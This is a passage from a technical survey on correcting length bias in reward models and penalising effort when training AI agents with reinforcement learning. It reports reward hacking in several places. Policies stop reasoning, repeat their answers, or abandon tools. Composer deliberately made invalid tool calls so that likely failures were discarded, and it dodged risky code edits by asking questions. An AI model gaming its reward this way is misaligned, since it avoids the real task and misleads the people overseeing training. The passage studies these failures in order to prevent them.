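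$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the policy's probability of writing the answer and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model's. Training applies the Bradley-Terry loss to these rewards. The logarithm of an answer's probability is a sum over its tokens, so length can add up. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01, a 200-token answer gains 2 and a 400-token answer gains 4, before the factor $\beta$.

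Two corrections date from 2024. Park, Rafailov and colleagues, in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, added a length penalty to the objective, as Cai and colleagues note in their account of earlier work. If the penalty is $\alpha$ per token, the loss for a pair becomes

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)} + \alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\right)$$

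When the winner is longer, the added term attributes part of the preference to length, which leaves less for the policy to learn from the pair. The plus sign is therefore correct, even though it seems to reward a long winner.

At the start of training both log-ratios are zero, so without the length term each pair's update has a weight of 0.5. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, the weight falls to $\sigma(-1)$, or 0.27, when the winner is 100 tokens longer than the loser, and rises to 0.73 when it is 100 tokens shorter, which is almost three times as much. The penalty per token is the same for every prompt, including those that need a long answer.

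SimPO, by Meng, Xia and Chen, drops the starting model and, as *Bias Fitting* summarises it, adds length normalisation and a target margin. The reward is the average log-probability per token:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi(y \mid x)$$

If every token has a log-probability of −0.5, a 200-token answer totals −100 and a 400-token answer totals −200, but both average −0.5 per token. Averaging removes this effect of length, but if annotators chose answers because they were long, training on their choices still teaches the policy to write long answers.

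### How much to correct

Huang and colleagues also provide a setting that subtracts only part of the average, for cases where length and quality are related. In the worked example, subtracting half of the average gives 0.55 for the 200-token answer and 0.65 for the 400-token one, so the longer answer still scores higher. The shorter answer scores higher once the share subtracted exceeds two-thirds. One cannot tell from the scores and lengths which share is right.

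#### A different weight for each prompt

Bu and colleagues argue that the right amount depends on the question. Their reward model keeps ODIN's length head and adds a third head, which reads only the prompt and decides how much length should count:

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + p(x)\,l(x,y)$$

Suppose a short answer has a quality score of 1.0 and a length score of 0.2, while a long one has 0.8 and 0.6. Each answer's total is its quality score plus $p$ times its length score. For a request for a definition, $p$ might be 0.1, and the short answer scores higher, 1.02 to 0.86. For a request for a full explanation, $p$ might be 1, and the long answer scores higher, 1.4 to 1.2.

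The team compared this adaptive model with three others on WebGPT. They sorted test pairs into length-sensitive and length-neutral groups by the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers. The last column gives the average answer length of a policy trained on each reward model. The starting model's answers averaged 198 tokens.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors on length-neutral pairs | Errors on length-sensitive pairs | Tokens after training |
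|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 64.2% | 19.5% | 261 |
| Trained on length-balanced data | 59.1% | 37.2% | 44.3% | 125 |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 39.1% | 45.1% | 206 |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 46.6% | 30.5% | 228 |

ODIN and data balancing both reduced one kind of error but increased the other, and both lowered overall accuracy. The adaptive model avoided that loss. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the policy trained with the adaptive model in 37% of comparisons and the one trained with the ordinary model in 28%, with the rest tied. A bias toward long answers wouldn't explain this lead, because the ordinary model's policy wrote longer answers.

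ODIN overcorrected here, but in the bias-fitting experiments it was still much more accurate on pairs where the longer answer won. The two studies used different preference data and base models, so a developer can't assume that a method that overcorrects on one dataset will overcorrect on another.

Because the two groups depend on the answers' lengths, the table doesn't show whether the third head captures the question's meaning. A test on forum questions about academia, cooking, baking and law gives better evidence. The adaptive model's reliance on length varied by topic roughly as it did in human ratings, and followed them more closely than ODIN's did. But a policy can still earn reward from the adaptive model by writing more wherever the prompt head gives length a high weight.

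#### A scorer that favored short answers

In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) had to correct a bias in the opposite direction. Their scorer was a critic, a network that PPO normally trains alongside the policy to predict how likely an unfinished solution is to succeed. They trained the critic on mathematics problems with a plain correctness check, froze it, and used its prediction at the end of each response as the reward. The reward was therefore learned from the correctness of answers rather than from preferences.

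Longer responses received lower scores, partly because they were less often correct. The average score fell from 0.88 for the shortest tenth of responses to 0.13 for the longest tenth, while accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.14. But the reward model was also biased against longer responses, since score and length had a correlation of −0.43 even among responses to the same problem with the same outcome.

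In an early run that used the raw score as the reward, the policy shortened its responses by 73% within 100 steps and, in effect, stopped reasoning. Over those steps, its accuracy on test problems fell by 17 points, and the gap between the average score and the true success rate grew from 0.19 to 0.70.

Li and colleagues estimated how the score changed with length separately for correct and incorrect responses, then averaged the two estimates. Subtracting the average score at each length would also have removed most of the deserved difference in score between short and long responses. Their method separates bias from accuracy much better, but it requires a sample of responses with known outcomes, which open-ended tasks don't have.

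They then trained four policies with different amounts of this correction. The correction's strength is its typical spread across responses to the same problem, divided by the score gap between correct and incorrect responses. Accuracy is measured on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition on which the starting policy scored 21.2%.

| Strength of correction | Change in response length | Best accuracy | Final accuracy | Training steps |
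|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −35.2% | 23.8% | 17.1% | 87 |
| 16% | −4.2% | 24.2% | 22.1% | 141 |
| 34% | +12.8% | 25.4% | 19.6% | 220 |
| 56% | +33.6% | 29.2% | 16.2% | 257 |

The runs lasted for different numbers of steps, so the sizes of the changes aren't strictly comparable, but their direction is clear. Without a correction, the policy exploited the bias toward short responses. A strong correction introduced the opposite bias, which the policy then exploited.

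The run with the strongest length correction reached the highest accuracy of all, above the 25.0% peak of a policy trained on real correctness labels, but then had the worst collapse. By step 250, its policy was stating its answer 68 times per response, up from fewer than two at the start. These restatements were rarely verbatim, so a simple repetition filter would have missed most of them.

The 16% setting kept length almost constant, but a developer could find it only by trying several. Li and colleagues found a sturdier solution, which was to turn the corrected score into a pass or fail:

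$$\hat r(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } v(x,y) - b(\mathrm{len}(y)) > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $v$ is the critic's score, $b$ is the length correction and $\tau$ is a threshold, set so that the share of passes in the sample matches the share of correct responses. Once a response passes, changing its length to raise the score further adds no reward. In three runs of more than 300 steps, the policy's average response length stayed within 13% of its starting value, although the correction was stronger than any in the table. With a threshold but no length correction, the policy shortened its responses by 20% in 100 steps.

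Training was more stable but reached a lower peak. After 300 steps, one of these policies averaged 41.1% on four tests, close to the 41.8% of a policy trained on real labels, but the starting policy had already scored 40.0%. The threshold also let through more wrong answers over time. The pass rate started at most one point above the true success rate and was about five points above it by step 300.

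Li and colleagues trained with PPO. With GRPO, a pass-or-fail reward would have another advantage, because small score differences on tasks the policy already reliably solves could no longer change the policy.

### Updating the reward during training

A developer usually fits a correction to answers from before training, but the policy may later write answers unlike any of them. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, tested whether it helps to keep updating the reward. Their reward came from a classifier that tells model-written demonstrations, which served as the expert examples, from the policy's own answers:

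$$r(x,y) = \log D\big(\phi(x,y)\big)$$

$D$ is the estimated probability that an answer is a demonstration, much like the discriminator's output in the robot experiments described earlier. The classifier uses eight features $\phi$: a helpfulness score, a harmlessness score, five measures of topic, and the answer's length. The team fitted the classifier only once for the frozen version, but refitted it on the policy's recent answers throughout training for the updated version.

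Both policies started from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on the demonstrations, which averaged 532 tokens. Average length rose from 574 to 1,480 tokens under the frozen reward, but only from 553 to 648 under the updated reward.

The frozen classifier had given length a positive weight, and nothing corrected that weight as the answers grew. By the end, it scored a demonstration above one of the policy's answers only about 8% of the time, even though it was meant to recognise demonstrations. An updated classifier can learn that very long answers now come from the policy, so extra length no longer raises the score.

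A judge model preferred the frozen run's answers to those of the original Qwen model in 58.1% of decided comparisons, against 85.8% for the updated run. With length removed from the features, the frozen and updated runs scored 83.7% and 84.6%, so dropping the feature worked about as well as updating the reward. Removing length is easy with eight named features, but an ordinary reward model takes the whole text as input and has no separate length feature to remove.

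The runaway growth also depended on the starting model. Policies trained from the original Qwen model, without the fine-tuning, didn't show it under either version of the reward.

Updating the classifier was easy in this experiment because its training labels only indicate whether an answer came from the demonstrations or the policy. To update a reward model trained on preferences, a developer needs new judgments of the policy's current answers. If the people or models who supply those judgments favor long answers, each update will reinforce the reward model's bias toward length.

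## Charging an agent for steps, tool calls and tokens

An effort penalty deducts reward as an agent uses more tokens, steps or tool calls. Unlike the corrections above, it doesn't depend on an estimate of the scorer's bias, and it also discourages padding that a plain correctness check doesn't penalize. The developer has to choose what to count, what to compare the count with, and how to combine the penalty with the reward for success. A poor choice can teach the agent to stop before finishing the task, which is usually worse than padding.

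### What to count

Tool calls are a natural unit to charge for because each one uses more compute than it first appears to. Ye and colleagues point out that the model processes a call's output again at every later step.

But an agent that pays for only one kind of effort can switch to another. *SlimSearcher* (2026), which trains web agents, warns that a charge on tool calls alone may lead the agent to write more reasoning to make up for reading fewer pages. It therefore charges for tokens too, by multiplying the reward by

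$$\frac{2}{1+e^{\rho}}$$

where $\rho$ is the run's excess length relative to the shortest correct run in its group. A run twice as long as the shortest keeps 54% of its reward, and one three times as long keeps 24%.

An agent penalized for one kind of effort doesn't always shift to another. Ye and colleagues penalized only tool calls, yet one of their trained agents also wrote 45% fewer tokens than before. A developer can check for a shift by tracking tokens even when the penalty doesn't cover them.

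Tool outputs are a harder case because the agent chooses what to open but not how long it is. *FrogNano* (2026) penalizes a small coding agent for the length of its reasoning, messages and tool-call text, but not for tool outputs. This avoids penalizing the agent when it has to read a long file, but it also gives the agent no incentive to read only the relevant part. Composer 2, a coding agent from Cursor, is penalized for tool outputs as well.

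For systems in which one agent directs several others at the same time, Moonshot's Kimi team counts "critical steps". At each stage, these are the directing agent's steps plus those of the subagent that takes the most steps. If the director takes one step and three subagents take 4, 6 and 10, the total is 21 steps but only 11 are critical. This measure suits users who care more about waiting time than cost. But the other two subagents could each pad their work to ten steps without raising the count.

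### What to compare the count with

The simplest reference point is one fixed target for all tasks. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) trains a model to direct tools and other agents, and discourages tool use above a target cost. When the researchers cut the target from 8 to 4, accuracy fell by 3.14 points, which they attribute to the agent becoming too cautious to cross-check its findings.

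A target should also be only an upper limit. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that generates search queries, notes that a model rewarded for approaching an exact length can repeat itself to reach that length.

Another option is to compare each run with the shortest successful run in its group, as *SlimSearcher* does. This reference adapts to the task without any preparation, but it also changes as the policy changes. If the agent guesses the answer correctly even once without using a tool, the reference drops to zero calls, and every run that looked the answer up counts as using too many.

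Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, keep the group's minimum as a reference but charge less on hard tasks. If $d$ is the share of runs in the group that failed, $m$ the number of calls in a run and $n$ the fewest in any correct run, the reward is

$$\tilde R = \big[d + (1-d)\,e^{-\beta(m-n)}\big]\,R$$

where $R$ is the original reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the charge. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the padded run in the film example keeps 58% of its reward if 15 of 16 runs succeed, but 89% if only 4 do. At least two runs in every group of 16 have no access to tools, so that training can compare answers with and without them.

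A program computed the reward by comparing answers with references. On four sets of search questions, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged an F1 score of 51.6 with 2.08 tool calls, against 46.8 with 2.87 calls under ordinary GRPO. On mathematics it scored 63.5% against 60.2%, with almost the same number of calls (0.99 and 0.96). The method also gives extra weight to some tokens according to the model's confidence, so the penalty may not account for all of the gain in accuracy.

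### Subtracting the charge or multiplying by success

Suppose a correct answer receives a reward of 1. The table compares a penalty that subtracts 0.15 for every tool call with one that multiplies the reward by 0.9 for each call beyond three.

| Run | Subtracting | Multiplying |
|---|---|---|
| Three calls, correct | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Nine calls, correct | −0.35 | 0.53 |
| Two calls, wrong guess | −0.30 | 0 |
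| No calls, wrong guess | 0 | 0 |

With the charge subtracted, the two-call wrong guess scores higher than the nine-call correct run, and a wrong guess with no calls scores higher than both. A smaller charge only moves the problem to longer tasks. At 0.05 per call, the film runs are ranked correctly, but an agent that solves a task in 21 calls earns −0.05, less than it would by giving up at once.

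Subtracting a penalty for effort also affects tasks that the agent never solves. When every run in a GRPO group fails, a correctness check alone gives no training signal. With the penalty, the run that gave up soonest gets the highest reward, so training encourages the agent to give up on the tasks that most need work.

Multiplying by success avoids both problems, because every failed run earns zero however few resources it used. Deducting the charge only from successful runs has the same effect, as long as the deduction never exceeds the reward for success. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) tested this restriction on written reasoning. Rewarding short answers only when they were correct gave higher accuracy and shorter answers than rewarding all short answers. The researchers explain that if wrong answers can earn the length reward, a short wrong answer may score about the same as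 a long correct one, which weakens the pressure to shorten correct answers.

Multiplying the correctness score by a brevity factor can also be too severe. *HMPO* (2026), another study of written reasoning, prefers multiplication to adding a brevity bonus, because with a bonus even a very long correct answer would keep the full point for correctness. But if the factor can approach zero, a long success earns hardly more than a failure, and on a hard task every success may be long. A floor on the factor prevents this.

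Even with a floor, multiplication guarantees only that a successful run scores higher than a failed one, not that the agent will choose the more reliable approach. If a thorough approach always succeeds but keeps 70% of its reward, a quick approach that succeeds 75% of the time and keeps its full reward has a higher average score. The developer therefore has to set the penalty's strength according to how much accuracy they would give up to save a call.

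### OTC-PO

An early method of this kind for agents is OTC-PO, by Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*. It multiplies a plain correctness check by a factor that depends on the number of calls $m$ in the run and the smallest number $n$ in any correct run found so far for the same question. The factor simplifies to

$$r_{\text{tool}} = \begin{cases} \sin\!\left(\dfrac{\pi m}{m+n}\right) & \text{if } n > 0 \\[2ex] \cos\!\left(\dfrac{\pi m}{2m+c}\right) & \text{if } n = 0 \end{cases}$$

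where $c$ sets how quickly the reward falls. With $n$ at 3, the short run in the film example earns 1, the padded run earns 0.71 and the wrong guess earns nothing. A 30-call success would earn only 0.28. The PPO version has one run per question and therefore no group to compare with, so it always uses the cosine.

The researchers also tried adding the tool factor to the correctness reward. They found this unstable, and the model increased its reward by making fewer calls without getting the answer right.

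They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 to answer questions with a search engine. The baseline was Search-R1, which uses the correctness check alone. These are the results on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions.

| Model and algorithm | Accuracy, baseline | Accuracy, OTC-PO | Calls, baseline | Calls, OTC-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 40.3% | 35.5% | 1.74 | 1.01 |
| 3B, GRPO | 40.4% | 44.4% | 1.43 | 1.01 |
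| 7B, PPO | 44.9% | 44.6% | 3.28 | 1.04 |
| 7B, GRPO | 39.9% | 44.4% | 1.70 | 0.99 |

The 7-billion-parameter model trained with PPO made 68% fewer tool calls with almost no loss of accuracy. On five other question sets, it was more accurate than its baseline with about half the calls or fewer. The GRPO version didn't always transfer as well. On 2Wiki, where questions need facts from more than one source, its calls fell from 2.52 to 0.94 and its accuracy dropped from 34.0% to 31.1%.

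The penalty may not account for the whole reduction in searches, because the team also changed the prompt to discourage unnecessary calls. They did not change the prompt when they trained models to solve math problems by running code, and calls still fell by 41% to 67%. The larger model's accuracy stayed at 36.7% on the 2024 AIME problems and fell from 26.7% to 23.3% on the 2025 ones, a difference of one problem in 30.

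To summarise the trade-off, Wang and colleagues define tool productivity as

$$\text{TP} = \frac{\text{correct answers}}{\text{tool calls}}$$

with both totals taken over the whole test. For the 7-billion-parameter PPO model, it rose from 0.136 correct answers per call to 0.429. The measure can hide a loss of accuracy, though. The smaller PPO model answered nearly 5 points fewer of the questions correctly, yet its productivity rose by 51%. An agent that guessed nearly everything and rarely searched would have a very high figure, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

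### CARE-PO

Ye and colleagues designed CARE-PO after their audit of removable calls. It differs from OTC-PO mainly in setting each task's budget before training, so the target doesn't tighten as the agent improves.

To set the budget $B$, a judge model reduces an existing successful run to the shortest chain of steps that still supports the answer, and $B$ is the length of that chain. The judge also lists the evidence the chain needs, and a second prompt checks whether an agent could realistically manage with that many calls. Since the reward always falls as calls rise, a mistaken budget makes the pressure to make fewer calls too strong or too weak but doesn't reverse it.

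The reward is

$$R = \big[s + (1-s)\,b\,E\big]\cdot\big[1 + 0.5\tanh\!\big(\gamma(1-u)\big)\big]$$

with a cost of

$$u = \frac{\text{calls} + \text{repeated calls}}{B} + (1 - E)$$

Here $s$ is 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one, and $E$ is the share of the listed evidence that the agent found. The steepness $\gamma$ sets how much each call lowers the reward, and $b$ gives failed runs some credit for their evidence. A program checks success, but a model judges whether the tool outputs contain each piece of evidence, so part of the reward is learned.

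The penalty counts each repeated call twice. It also increases for evidence the agent never gathered, so the agent can't reduce it by skipping necessary work.

In the film example, suppose the budget is three calls, the steepness is 1 and the evidence is complete in both successful runs. The short run has a cost of 1 and earns 1.0. The padded run makes nine calls, four of them repeats if reopening a page counts as one, so the charge is for 13 calls. Its cost is 4.33 and it earns 0.50. Without the double charge for repeats it would earn 0.52, because the curve is almost flat so far above the budget. The double charge matters much more near the budget, where a fourth call lowers the reward by 0.16 if it is new and by 0.29 if it repeats an earlier call.

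The run that makes two calls and guesses wrongly has found two of the three facts. The saved call and the missing fact cancel out, so its cost is 1 and it earns $2b/3$. Ye and colleagues keep $b$ below one third, so this is at most 0.22. No failed run can outscore a successful one, because a failed run earns at most $1.5b$, which is less than 0.5, and a successful run earns at least 0.5.

Near the budget, the penalty for an extra call is about 0.17 on a three-call task and 0.05 on a ten-call task. During training, the penalty is also larger when the prompt has a "low" effort tag than when it has a "high" one, so the user can choose between two levels of effort from the same trained model.

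#### Results on GAIA

The team trained three sizes of Qwen3.5 on 300 tasks and tested them on 165 questions from GAIA, with up to 20 calls per question. They also reimplemented OTC-PO for comparison.

| Model | Version | Success | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Untrained | 27.5% | 8.27 |
| 4B | OTC-PO | 28.1% | 4.14 |
| 4B | CARE-PO, low effort | 31.9% | 5.01 |
| 4B | CARE-PO, high effort | 31.9% | 7.60 |
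| 9B | Untrained | 40.2% | 8.26 |
| 9B | OTC-PO | 40.6% | 5.01 |
| 9B | CARE-PO, low effort | 39.8% | 3.42 |
| 9B | CARE-PO, high effort | 43.8% | 4.44 |
| 27B | Untrained | 51.3% | 10.66 |
| 27B | OTC-PO | 52.1% | 5.57 |
| 27B | CARE-PO, low effort | 57.4% | 5.20 |
| 27B | CARE-PO, high effort | 54.7% | 6.12 |

CARE-PO both raised success and reduced calls in five of the six cases. In the sixth, the 9B model with the low tag, success was statistically unchanged and calls fell by 59%.

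More than half of the fall in calls came from having fewer runs that used all 20 calls. The untrained 9B model did this on 15.6% of its runs, almost always without reaching a correct answer, and the low-effort version did it on 1.4%. The low-effort version also made 57.5% fewer calls on the 37 questions that both versions always answered correctly.

A judge model classified 21% of the tool calls that training had removed from the 9B low-effort agent as necessary, 58% as repeats and 20% as adding nothing new. The penalty for missing evidence did little to protect the success rate, which was 39.8% with it and 39.6% without it. The only clear change without the penalty was that failed runs made more calls.

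#### Results on other questions

The results were weaker on four held-out question sets. At 27B, the trained model's success rate did not differ significantly from the untrained model's at either effort level. At 4B, neither effort level did significantly worse than the untrained model, and high effort did significantly better on three of the four sets. But at 9B, both effort levels did worse on all four. On 2Wiki, for example, success fell from 75.8% to 63.2% at low effort and to 70.4% at high effort.

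Most of these questions need only two facts, so there was little to cut before the agent started skipping necessary searches. The 9B model also cut calls the most, to 23% of the earlier number with the low tag. An agent that learns to save calls on long tasks can therefore make too few on short ones, and testing on GAIA alone would not have revealed this.

### Composer 2's concave penalty

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a penalty in a commercial product. It needs no budget for each task. Instead, it converts a run's total effort $x$ into a cost of

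$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q} - 1}{k(1-q)}$$

where $k$ and $q$ control how quickly the curve flattens. The effort $x$ is a weighted sum of thinking tokens, tool-call tokens, tool-output tokens, tokens in the final message, the number of tool calls and the number of turns.

If we take $k = 1$ and $q = 2$ for illustration, the penalty simplifies to $x/(1+x)$. A fourth unit of effort then adds 0.05 to the penalty, and a tenth adds 0.009. Cursor says it uses a penalty of this shape because users notice a little extra effort much more on a quick task than on one that takes hundreds of tool calls.

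The drawback is that waste late in a long run is barely penalized. If each call in the film example is one unit, the six useless calls add 0.15 to the penalty. In a run that already has 100 calls, the same six would add about 0.0006. The curve doesn't distinguish a run that is long because the task is hard from one that is long because the agent has been padding.

Cursor adds the penalty to the reward instead of multiplying it by success, but the penalty flattens as it grows, which makes this safer than a fixed penalty per call. When $q$ is above 1, the penalty before weighting can never exceed $1/(k(q-1))$, which is 1 in the example. If the developer gives the penalty a weight of 0.5 and a correct solution is worth 1, an extremely long success still scores above a failure with no penalty. But long failures score below short ones, so the agent still has a reason to give up quickly on tasks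 it can't solve.

Cursor reports that penalties of this kind led the model to make several tool calls in parallel. This fits the formula, because parallel calls take fewer turns. It may also help users, who get the same information sooner.

Cursor also chose not to divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, because of the magnifying effect described earlier. Ordinary GRPO keeps that division, so an effort penalty added to it is likely to act much more strongly on mastered tasks than the penalty's size suggests.

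A penalty on the whole run also does little to identify which call was wasteful. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of a call to a tool that doesn't exist, which hardly changes the final reward when it is one error among hundreds of calls. Cursor therefore inserted a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and trained Composer 2.5 to behave at that turn without the hint as it did with it. Developers could plausibly use the same method on repeated searches, though Cursor's examples concern tool errors, coding style and communication.

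### Other penalties from 2026

The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a method called Toggle, which alternates between training phases with and without a token budget. The trainers set each problem's budget once, at the start, from the lengths of the model's correct responses. In the phases with a budget, a response that exceeds it gets no reward, but only if the model's average accuracy on that problem is already above a threshold.

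The alternation addresses a side effect of strict budgets. Models trained under them often failed to use extra tokens when these were later available for hard problems. When the team tried Toggle on an earlier model, K2 Thinking, it cut output by 25% to 30% on average, with a negligible effect on performance. Repeated checks of the same result became much less common.

*FrogNano* allows each successful run $N$ free tokens and charges for the rest on a logarithmic scale:

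$$R = 1 - \alpha\ln(n/N) \quad \text{for } n > N$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens the agent wrote. Each doubling beyond the allowance costs the same amount, about 0.07 if $\alpha$ is 0.1. Failed runs pay nothing.

Before applying the penalty, *FrogNano* discards from training any group whose runs all have the same outcome, so the penalty acts only on tasks that the agent sometimes fails. Chen and colleagues do nearly the opposite and penalize the agent most on tasks that it always solves. Their approach seems better for removing padding, since reliable success shows that the agent could succeed with less effort. *FrogNano*'s rule, however, keeps small differences in length from driving training on tasks the agent has mastered.

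### Doing too little

A length penalty can shorten runs by making the agent stop before it has found the answer. *Mitigating the Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation* (2026) reports that adding a length penalty to a search agent's training reduced its average run on BrowseComp-Plus, a hard web-research benchmark, from 5.41 turns to 4.66, but accuracy fell from 29.5% to 22.6%. One version of the paper's distillation-based alternative reached 29.6% accuracy with an average of 4.93 turns, which suggests that the agent could have taken somewhat fewer turns without losing accuracy.

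#### Collapse to no tool calls

In the extreme case, an agent stops using its tools altogether. The 27B model that Ye and colleagues trained with OTC-PO averaged 0.01 calls per run after step 300. When they repeated the comparison with 1,000 training steps, the model's tool use collapsed again and its success rate in training also fell. The OTC-PO results for 27B in the GAIA table come from a version saved before the collapse.

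OTC-PO gives a wrong answer no reward however few calls it took, so the formula doesn't directly favour failing with few calls. The moving reference, $n$, probably contributes, because it falls to zero if a run happens to guess right without a tool. A correct three-call run then earns 0.59 instead of 1 when $c$ is 4. Recovery is also difficult because GRPO gets no signal from a group in which every run fails without making a call.

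CARE-PO addresses this by adding the original successful run to each group of eight new ones. If the new runs all fail, the old run raises the group's average reward, so failures without any evidence get negative advantages and the successful run gets a positive one. In the last fifth of training, between 0.3% and 2.2% of runs made no calls, depending on the model's size. The OTC-PO models at 4B and 9B didn't collapse either, so the moving reference makes collapse possible but not certain.

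*When Credit Turns Against Tools* found that training with a plain correctness check discouraged tool calls, and an effort penalty may add to this effect. In that study, wrong runs contained more tool-call text per turn than correct ones, and the difference grew from 24 tokens in the first 200 training steps to 122 in the next 300.

#### Broken calls and avoided edits

An agent can also learn to do too little when inaction is the only outcome its reward never penalises. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes two cases at Cursor. They trained Composer on sessions with real users and based the reward on how those users responded, rather than on a simple correctness check.

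At first, the trainers discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail at a task, because discarded examples carried no penalty. If a likely failure has an expected reward of −0.5 and a discarded run counts as 0, making an invalid call raises the expected reward by 0.5. The trainers fixed this by keeping the invalid calls as negative examples.

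In the other case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made to code, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question, since it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Some of those questions may have been useful, but the incentive to ask never reversed, and the share of responses with an edit would have kept falling steeply. The team noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

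A penalty on tool calls that left out questions would have made this second problem worse. In the ride-hailing study described earlier, people minded an unnecessary message about twice as much as an unnecessary tool call, so the penalty should count questions too. The developer should also track how often the agent edits, searches, asks questions and stops without acting, because a sudden fall in average effort can look like the penalty is working when the agent has only learned to avoid the work.

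### Using a penalty with a learned score

Most of these rewards, including those of OTC-PO, *SlimSearcher* and Chen and colleagues, start with a check of whether the answer is correct. CARE-PO adds a model's judgment of the evidence to an automatic check of success. Cursor also rewards coding style and communication, and Kimi uses judges alongside verified rewards, but neither account isolates the effect of an effort penalty on a judged score. The accuracy figures above come from questions with known answers, so they do not show how an effort penalty affects an agent that writes market reports or plans holidays. Ye and colleagues name tasks without a single success criterion as future work.

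Multiplying by an efficiency factor doesn't carry over directly, because it relies on zero meaning failure, and a reward model trained on preferences has no fixed zero. If the model gives the short film run 2.0 and the padded run 2.1, an efficiency factor of 0.5 on the padded run reduces its reward to 1.05, and the short run wins. Subtracting 5 from both original scores leaves the model's preferences unchanged, but the rewards after applying the factor become −3.0 and −1.45, and the padded run wins. The formula of Chen and colleagues has a small version of this flaw. A badly formatted run scores −1, and extra tool calls shrink the multiplier, which raises the score toward zero.

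Subtracting a charge avoids the problem, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change how the runs rank. In the same example, any charge above 0.017 per call would put the short run ahead. But subtraction brings back the risk that a short failed run outscores a long successful one, and the right charge depends on the scale of the reward model's scores.

The developer could instead turn the learned score into a pass or fail, as in the critic experiments of the previous section, and apply the penalty only to runs that pass. The penalty's effect then depends on how well the scorer recognises failure. Suppose a thorough run always passes but keeps only 70% of its reward after the penalty, while a quick guess that passes keeps all of it. If the scorer passes 75% of confident guesses, guessing gets a higher average reward even when every guess is wrong. Before adding the penalty, a developer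 can have people grade a sample of short runs that the scorer passed, and repeat the check during training as runs get shorter.

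## Checking whether a correction holds when agents act over many steps

Developers usually test a length correction on existing outputs, checking that the corrected scores no longer rise with length and still agree with human preferences. But a policy trained on those scores may produce outputs unlike the ones tested. The correction may fail on these new outputs, or the policy may learn to exploit another flaw in the reward.

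Lamparth and colleagues call the second outcome "reward bias substitution". A reward model can give higher scores to several unwanted features at once, such as length, a confident tone and agreement with the user. If a correction removes only the reward for length, the policy can still raise its score through the other features.

### Why scores on existing outputs aren't enough

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing a policy trained with it to one trained without it. The category depends on whether true quality changed and whether any unwanted feature other than length changed.

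| True quality | No other unwanted feature changes | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Another category is corrections whose results depend on the data used to fit them. For example, a method might work when fitted to human votes but overcorrect when fitted to a judge's votes.

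Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test outputs can distinguish between success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the developer knows the true quality of every test output.

The proof uses a small example. Suppose each answer has a length, a level of confidence and a true quality, all on the same scale, and the reward model adds the three together. The correction removes length from the sum. In the test data the three features are unrelated, so the corrected score ignores length and loses nothing. What happens in training depends on how the features go together in the starting model's answers. With β as the strength of the penalty for drifting from that model, the correction changes the trained policy's averages by

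$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\rho_{LC}}{\beta} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}} = -\frac{\rho_{LQ}}{\beta}$$

where $\rho_{LC}$ is the correlation between length and confidence in the starting model's answers, and $\rho_{LQ}$ is the correlation between length and quality. With β at 1, four starting models give four different outcomes from the same correction and the same test scores.

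| $\rho_{LC}$ | $\rho_{LQ}$ | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The original proof gives $\rho_{LC}$ the opposite sign in the two middle rows, so confidence falls there. The definition counts a change in either direction, so a correction can count as substitution even when it makes the other unwanted feature less common.

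The theorem shows that the four outcomes can look identical, but not how often they do. Test scores still have some predictive value. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025) with ten reward models, in which accuracy on a standard benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results under best-of-N and 0.61 under PPO.

The theorem also relies on the test data differing from the starting model's outputs. A developer who samples from the starting model and knows β can weight each sample by $e^{r/\beta}$ to estimate what the trained policy would do. The estimate is poor when that policy often writes things the starting model rarely writes. Long runs probably make this worse. If training doubles the probability of each of 20 choices in a run, the whole run becomes about a million times as likely, and a sample of runs from the starting model may not contain it.

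#### What evidence is enough

A second theorem describes evidence that does distinguish the outcomes. The developer measures true quality and every suspected unwanted feature in the outputs of both policies, and the differences between the policies determine which outcome occurred. This evidence can rule out substitution only onto features the developer measured.

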